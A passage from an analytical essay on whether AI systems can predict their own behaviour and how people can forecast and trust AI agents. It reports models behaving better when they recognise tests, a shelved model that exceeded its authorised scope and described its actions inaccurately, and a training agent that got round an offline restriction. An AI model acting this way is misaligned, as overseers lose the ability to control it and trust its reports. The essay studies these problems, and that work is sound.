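All four learned to predict the habit much better, but the training also changed the habit. Suppose a model agrees too readily 30 per cent of the time, and its developers train it to say "30 per cent". If the training lowers the rate to 20 per cent, that answer is now wrong. The developers could measure the rate again and retrain the model, but this might move the rate again. They need a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is still accurate after the model has been trained to give it. Pollsters have a similar problem when publishing a forecast affects turnout, although here it is the training that changes the behaviour,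 not the announcement of the prediction.

Blandfort and Pawar say that a trained model's forecasts of its own behaviour partly describe how it behaved before training, and they give Llama as the example. Qwen is a better example by their figures, because its forecasts matched its behaviour before training more closely than its behaviour afterwards. Llama's behaviour changed the most, but its forecasts matched its new behaviour more closely than its old behaviour.

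The models' gains were also narrow. Training on the habit of agreeing improved their self-reports about how they treated different applicants, though partly because it made their behaviour more typical and so easier for anyone to predict. It did not consistently improve their self-reports about exam accuracy or about giving up correct answers.

The researchers then repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*. Llama's accuracy at predicting its own answers to single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent. But Llama's descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved (from 0.18 to 0.19), and Qwen's improved only a little (from 0.13 to 0.20).

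The difference between predicting a single answer and predicting average behaviour explains much of the apparent conflict with Binder and colleagues, who tested single answers. A chess player can work out her next move and tell you what it is, yet have no idea how often she attacks too early. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its answer while reading the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report that answer. On their account, the model never computes its average behaviour over hundreds of situations, so it can only memorise that figure. They offer this as an interpretation and haven't looked inside the models to test it.

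### Learning to report internal states

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report on their internal workings. Proprioception is the sense by which you know where your arm is when your eyes are closed. Many language models contain sub-networks, called experts, and send each word or part of a word to only a few of them. Geiping asked the models, for example, which expert in layer 17 they had ranked highest for the word "cat". The text doesn't contain the answer, but anyone with access to the model's computations can check it. Other questions were about how uncertain the model had been of the next word, or at which layer it had settled on a prediction.

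Training changes these states too, so Geiping's training program read each correct answer from the model's current computation rather than storing the answers in advance. With outdated answers, a model could improve only by guessing from the context, for example by memorising which expert usually handles "cat". Geiping also gave less weight to cases that a model could get right by such memorising.

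Models learned most of the tasks, including some with 256 experts in each layer, but couldn't learn to report how much weight the top expert had received. When the correct answer had changed during training, the trained models mostly gave the current one. When Geiping artificially switched experts, the models reported the switched experts more often than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. When two experts were almost exactly tied, a model could name one of the pair but could only guess which of them it had used.

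These results don't contradict the poor self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves*. Geiping's models were trained, and they reported single events that had already happened inside them. Knowing which expert handled "cat" doesn't let a model predict whether it will lie under pressure. The training left honesty broadly unchanged, but made models slightly better at answering questions about what they would say to hypothetical prompts. Keeping the answers current this way would be much harder for tendencies, because someone would have to measure the model's behaviour again over many conversations after every change to it.

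### Predicting a choice without the reasoning

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for models with no special training. They gave models four tasks: predicting one of the first ten words of their own reply, forecasting their choice in an ethical dilemma, identifying which of five similar questions had produced one of their answers, and writing clues from which a fresh copy of themselves could guess a secret word. Overall, models did better on these tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks about them, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

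The dilemmas come closest to testing whether a model can foresee its own choice. The researchers first had a model reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how likely it was to choose each option. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. They also asked it to answer the dilemma immediately, in case its first reaction already matched the choice it made after reasoning.

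Suppose a model chooses option A 80 per cent of the time after reasoning. Its immediate answer gives A a probability of 50 per cent, and its forecast gives A 75 per cent. The researchers measured the distance between such probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. In this example, the divergence from the reasoned choices is about 0.19 for the immediate answer and 0.007 for the forecast. GPT-5.2's forecasts were likewise much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

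Naphade and colleagues conclude that models can access their long-term behaviour without acting it out. But their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When they asked it to predict itself, it spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which they think led to a broader and more careful analysis. Asking for a prediction may therefore just have improved the quick answer. Similarly, a person who asks himself what he would think after a night's sleep may choose more sensibly, even if he can't predict what he would actually think in the morning.

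The difference between single answers and general tendencies can't fully explain why this study's results differ from those of *Strangers to Themselves*, because the models there were also given the exact items and forecast their response to each one. The choice of items may matter. Naphade and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which three models disagreed enough, so a general theory of AI assistants would have been less useful for prediction. But they didn't ask models what a capable AI system in general would choose after reasoning, or check whether closely related models predicted a model as well as it predicted itself. If GPT-5.2's answers about AI systems in general matched its choices as well as its forecasts about itself did, those forecasts would be no evidence of self-knowledge.

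## What predictability contributes to trust in AI systems

Language models are mostly poor at forecasting their own behaviour, so people who want to know how an AI system will behave have to predict it themselves. How hard that is depends on what they need to foresee. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, pay its suppliers. The finance director wants to know whether the agent will pay the right invoices on time, but doesn't care what order it opens its files in. A regulator may only want to be sure that the agent never takes money from a customer's account.

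### Moves, outcomes and limits

You can predict that a strong chess player will beat a weak one without being able to predict her moves. In the Elo system for rating players, someone rated *D* points above her opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half. With a lead of 400 points, she should score about 0.91 per game. This forecast requires only the two players' ratings. If you could predict each of her moves, you could play them yourself and be as good at chess as she is.

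In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that we can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than we are, even if we know its goals. He reasons that if a person could always predict exactly what the system would decide, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. Yampolskiy treats this unpredictability as an obstacle to making such systems safe, though he accepts that we may be able to predict the result they will reach.

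To trust an AI system, we may often need to know only that certain limits will hold. You can't predict a chess program's next move, but you can be sure it won't move a rook diagonally if the software that runs the board accepts only legal moves. Similarly, a bank can refuse any payment above $500 that a purchasing agent requests. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predicting everything a system does is often impractical and sometimes undesirable, because people use AI partly to get results they couldn't have produced themselves. It recommends predicting indicators such as success and safety instead.

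However, the bank's limit wouldn't stop the agent from making fifty payments of $490 to the same fraudster. A limit prevents only the harms its designer thought of, and a system more intelligent than the designer may find others. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore weak against limits that can be stated exactly and enforced from outside, but much stronger against a limit such as "do nothing harmful", because enforcing it requires someone to judge each action.

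*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) presents a mathematical objection to predicting even whether an agent is safe. For any program that examines agents and always answers "safe" or "unsafe", we can write an agent that first runs this checker on itself. If the checker answers "safe", the agent makes a dangerous request, and if it answers "unsafe", the agent makes a harmless one. The checker is wrong about this agent whatever its task, much as Askell's machine is always wrong about Bob.

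But rejecting a harmless agent is a less serious mistake than approving a dangerous one, and the proof allows for a cautious checker that makes only the first mistake. DupocBot was similarly cautious. It never cooperated with a defector, but it failed to recognize some cooperators. A regulator who approved only agents proved safe would probably reject nearly every large language model, so in practice regulators have to rely on probabilities.

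### Forecasting success task by task

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their co-authors call their research programme "Predictable AI". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates its aim with six self-driving systems that all have the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One has trouble on winding roads, another has trouble in fog, and two others fail in no simple pattern. Suppose half the roads are winding, and the first system succeeds on 95 per cent of straight roads and 30 per cent of winding ones. Its owner can raise its success rate to 95 per cent by using it only on straight roads. The owner of a car that succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time on every road can't improve its success rate by choosing where to drive.

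Predictability also matters for legal liability, which often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether anyone could have predicted the harm by diligently using available methods, not only whether the system's designers did. Better forecasting methods would then make developers responsible for more of the harm their systems cause.

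The programme's main results appeared in *Nature*, in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They had GPT-4o rate how much each question demanded, from 0 to "5 or more", on 18 scales such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A nineteenth measure records how hard it is to guess the answer. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's.

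The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One DeepSeek model, for example, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It correctly answers 90.5 per cent of a school mathematics benchmark, where a typical question requires only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It gets 13.3 per cent right on a set of olympiad problems, where those demands reach 4 and 5.

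For each language model, the researchers trained a simple statistical model that used only the 19 measures to estimate the chance that the language model would answer a question correctly. They tested these forecasters on questions like those used in training, and on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. An earlier version of the study, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives AUC figures for each language model.

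| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for all 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| A language model trained to forecast from the question's text (average) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The model's overall score alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who knows only a model's overall score has to make the same forecast for every question. The probabilities based on the 19 measures differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks.

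A forecaster with an AUC of 0.75 can be useful. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a firm's questions correctly, and a yes-or-no forecaster recognises 75 per cent of the questions the model will get right and 75 per cent of those it will get wrong. If the firm uses the model only when the forecaster predicts a right answer, the model will answer 65 questions in 100 and get about 92 per cent of them right. But people will have to answer the other 35, including 20 that the model would have got right.

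*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, claims about 88 per cent accuracy in forecasting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the forecasts were right.

The forecasts became least reliable for reasoning models such as o1, which were among the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues think forecasts got worse on new benchmarks mainly because the training questions covered too few of the possible combinations of demands. They also point to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models, so forecasters may need harder questions each time models improve. Also, o1 and GPT-4o are now old, and the study covered answering questions, not acting over many steps.

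Researchers have also begun to forecast whether agents will succeed. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026) predict whether a coding agent will complete a task nobody has tested it on. They describe each agent by its language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. They find that the same model can do better or worse depending on the scaffold, so a forecast about a model may not apply to every product that uses it.

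According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a forecast of failure made before the agent starts, based only on the properties of a coding task, can reach an AUC of 0.841. Systems that monitor the agent as it works have similar reported scores, so they may mostly be detecting hard tasks rather than signs that something is going wrong. This matters to a supervisor deciding whether to interrupt an agent halfway through a job.

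*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) adds that AUC can remain high even when estimates of each task's difficulty are poor. This could happen, for example, if the data include both strong and weak agents, because a forecaster who knows which agents are strong can rank successes above failures fairly well while knowing little about the tasks.

All these forecasts concern what a system can do, but the finance director also needs to know whether an agent that can divert money will do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, as well as capabilities. Propensities are harder to forecast because the failures that matter most may be too rare to show any pattern.

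### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent 1,000 test invoices and the agent never misuses an account. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5 per cent when *p* is above about 0.003. The company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence level is about 3/*n*.

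A failure rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The company would need about three million tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million uses. If the agent failed once in the first 1,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise to about 0.47 per cent.

The calculation assumes that each test provides new information. If the company wrote ten basic scenarios and made a hundred versions of each by changing names and amounts, the agent might behave the same way in every version of a scenario. The company would then effectively have only ten tests, and the limit would be about 26 per cent.

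The tests also have to resemble the agent's actual work. Suppose the agent never fails on ordinary invoices but misuses an account in 10 per cent of cases where the supplier has gone bankrupt. If invoices from bankrupt suppliers make up 5 per cent of the company's total but are missing from the tests, the failure rate in use will be 0.5 per cent. That is above the limit the company calculated, although its arithmetic was correct.

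*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) compares forecasts with later performance. A simulated agent learned from the earliest 80 per cent of a set of business cases, then handled the rest. At one setting, it was forecast to get 67.5 per cent of steps right without help, and it got 63.7 per cent. This is encouraging, but the later cases came from the same records as the earlier ones, so a company that gives an agent a different kind of work should expect larger forecasting errors.

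Agents are also less likely to complete jobs with more steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it would complete a 20-step job only 36 per cent of the time. Agents in that study did better than this calculation implies, because success at one step made success at later steps more likely.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, recommends that organisations keep measuring reliability instead of assuming that a capable model will be reliable. Monitoring an agent in use avoids some of the problems with tests because the cases are real, but the first failures may harm someone.

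### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. A person who knows an inspector is watching may work more carefully than usual, and the inspector will then overestimate how careful they normally are. Language models can often tell an artificial scenario from a real one, so testers can similarly overestimate how carefully a model normally behaves.

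Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models both test conversations and real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, which is evidence that awareness changes behaviour.

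According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

How much evaluation awareness weakens a clean record depends on how many of the tests the agent recognises. Suppose an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it passes all 1,000 tests. If it recognises a random 20.6 per cent of them, the other 794 are still informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 0.3 to 0.38 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, only 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent.

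An agent may be more likely to recognise some tests than others. A scenario in which it could easily steal money is more suspicious than an ordinary invoice. If the agent would steal in 1 per cent of situations, but recognises exactly those as tests and behaves well in them, it will pass every test while recognising only one in a hundred. A clean record can therefore be unreliable even if the agent rarely recognises tests. Researchers also usually measure awareness by what a model writes, so they could miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it.

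A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If an agent misbehaves even when it may suspect that someone is watching, it probably won't behave better when it thinks it is unobserved. However, an agent might behave worse in a test than outside it if it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests, it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking for further instructions. It also sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it behaved more deceptively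 than its predecessor.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other ways: it was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. An agent trained to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. The company wants the purchasing agent to try again later if it can't open a file because the server is down, but to stop and ask if it isn't allowed to open the file.

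Compared with earlier models, customers could have been more confident that GPT-6.1 Astra would finish a job, but should have been less confident that it would stay within certain limits. Forecasts of success on each task wouldn't have revealed this problem, because an agent that exceeds its authority may still complete the task.

An agent's unpredictability is a bigger problem when its reports are inaccurate. A company that can't predict what an agent will do can still use the agent's reports to find and correct mistakes, provided those reports are accurate. If they aren't, the company has to keep its own records of the agent's actions, and it can't use the reports to estimate how often the agent exceeds its authority.

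OpenAI had evidence of failures, so its decision didn't depend on how far a clean record can be trusted. If the tests had found no failures, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. The company planned to investigate the cause of the regression while it continued to refine the model.

The example also shows why one version's record may not carry over to the next. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Using GPT-5.6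 Sol's rate to predict GPT-6 Astra's would have given an estimate more than three quarters too low.

Developers who rely on enforced limits rather than on a model's tendency to stay in scope still face the risk that those limits will fail. Mint reports that on 20 September an agent in training, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, got round a restriction that should have kept it offline. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Limits may be enough for safety, as the reply to Yampolskiy holds, but only if their designers anticipate what the system will try and test the limits as carefully as the system itself.

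### Prediction, goodwill and commitment

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether predicting an agent well enough amounts to trusting it. Two imaginary purchasing agents illustrate the disagreement. The first would divert the company's money if it could, but the bank's controls prevent this, so it predictably pays 99.9 per cent of invoices correctly. The second tries to serve the company but is erratic, and sends one payment in ten to the wrong supplier.

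The sociologist Diego Gambetta defines trusting someone as thinking it likely enough that they will do something that benefits us, or at least doesn't harm us. By this definition, the company can trust the hostile agent with its invoices as long as the controls work, but it can't trust the erratic agent with them.

Annette Baier thought that trust depends on the other's goodwill, or at least on the absence of ill will. On her view, the company can only *rely* on the hostile agent, as a shopkeeper might rely on thieves to stay away while a police officer stands outside. The erratic agent has the right attitude, but that isn't enough reason to let it handle large payments.

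Katherine Hawley held that motives don't matter to trust. In her account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If the agents can have commitments, the company can trust the hostile one to pay its invoices and should distrust the erratic one despite its good intentions. If software can't have commitments, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Its developer can have them, though, so a customer might trust the developer and only rely on the product.

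In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Banu argues that we consider someone trustworthy only if we think they are competent, predictable and responsive. Competence includes having a skill and judging how to apply it to what someone needs. Predictability includes a consistent record and suitable reasons for doing what we count on the person to do. Responsiveness is a willingness to take our needs into account.

| | Hostile but predictable | Well-meaning but erratic |
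|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | Trust it while the controls work | Don't trust it with payments |
| Baier | Rely on it, but don't trust it | It has the right attitude, but may be too unreliable to use |
| Hawley | Trust it, if it can have commitments | Distrust it, if it can have commitments |
| Banu | Not trustworthy, because it isn't responsive | Not trustworthy, because it isn't predictable |

Banu doesn't think good intentions make up for unreliability, since we avoid leaving things we care about with unreliable people. She considers sincerity and keeping promises the most important signs of consistency. By these criteria, GPT-6.1 Astra was more competent but less trustworthy than its predecessor, because it was worse at reporting what it had done and at staying within its authority.

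The accounts differ less in practice than the table suggests, because an agent's motives are evidence about what it will do in new situations. The hostile agent built up its record while the bank's controls were working. If a software change opens a gap in those controls, that record is almost no guide to what the agent will do, whereas an agent with goodwill would probably go on paying the right suppliers. So a company that cares only about prediction still has reason to ask why an agent behaves well. But the company has to infer the answer from behaviour, and a hostile agent that recognises tests may behave just like a friendly one.

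Hinchman thinks we can trust someone's promise without first collecting evidence that they are reliable. In *Trust and Will*, he adds that if you rely on someone because you have judged from the evidence that they will prove reliable, you are relying on your own judgement rather than trusting them. On this view, a regulator who approves an AI system because of its test results doesn't trust the system.

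This seems the right attitude for a regulator. Giving strangers the benefit of the doubt is reasonable partly because we have long experience of people like them and most can do us only limited harm. We have little experience of new AI systems, and one system may handle millions of cases. Regulators should therefore ask for positive evidence of reliability, even if that evidence supports only reliance.

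### Whether an AI system could rely on people's promises

A developer might also want an AI system to rely on the developer. Suppose the developer suspects that a model has aims its training was meant to prevent, and offers it a reward for revealing them, such as money to spend on something the model values. The model has to do its part first, like Ana when she lends Ben $200. Once the model has revealed its aims, the developer has the information it wanted and could retrain the model without paying.

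If revealing its aims would be a loss of 1 by the model's own standards and the reward would be worth 5, the model should accept the offer only if its credence that the developer will deliver the reward is above 0.2. That credence is hard to reach because developers routinely test models in invented situations. If only one such offer in a thousand is genuine, the model's credence should start at no more than 0.001. More realistic tests make genuine offers harder for a model to recognise.

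To address this problem, Lukas Finnveden proposes in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that developers adopt a policy of honesty towards their models in certain circumstances. They could mark some messages with a special phrase and promise never to lie in a message that contains it. If models learned about the phrase in training and the developer kept to the policy, they could tell marked offers from invented ones. If 99 per cent of marked offers were genuine and the developer paid on 90 per cent of the genuine ones, a model's credence that it would be paid could be about 0.89.

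Under this policy, developers couldn't use marked messages in tests, so they couldn't directly test how a model would respond to a marked offer that wasn't genuine. A single deceptive message could also lead later models that read about it to distrust the phrase. These drawbacks make the policy informative, because a model would learn nothing from a phrase that developers could misuse freely.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that people and powerful AI systems with different aims could end up in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, with each side tempted to disable the other first. These rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly, so each would lose future gains by attacking. They base the proposal on human safety, so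 it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Under their proposal, an AI system could rely on courts to enforce the agreement, as strangers do when they sign a contract, so it wouldn't have to predict whether a particular company is honest. This resembles the view Banu attributes to Russell Hardin, that we trust people when we think it is in their interest to take our interests into account.

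One objection is that the people who grant these rights could take them away, so an AI system would have to predict how legislatures and courts would behave for as long as it wanted to hold property. Another is that property would give a hostile system more resources to do harm with. The argument from trade also depends on people continuing to have something that AI systems want. If a system could easily produce everything it needed, or safely seize it, the loss of future trade wouldn't deter it.

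Both proposals also assume a stable party to receive the promise. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, retrain it next month and retire it next year. If the developer promised a reward to one version, it is unclear whether a retrained version with different aims should receive it. The developer could reduce this problem by promising to spend the money on a named purpose. It could also give the money to an independent trustee in advance, so that the model has less to predict about the developer.

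Even then, the developer has a kind of control over the model that no human promiser has over the person who relies on him. Parfit's driver decides whether to believe the traveller by looking at his face. A developer can train a model to believe that people keep their promises to AI systems, whether or not they do. A model's confidence that it will be paid could therefore come from either the developer's record or its training. The model could find out which only by checking evidence that the developer hadn't selected, such as a trustee's accounts, and it would need some reason to think that the accounts were real.
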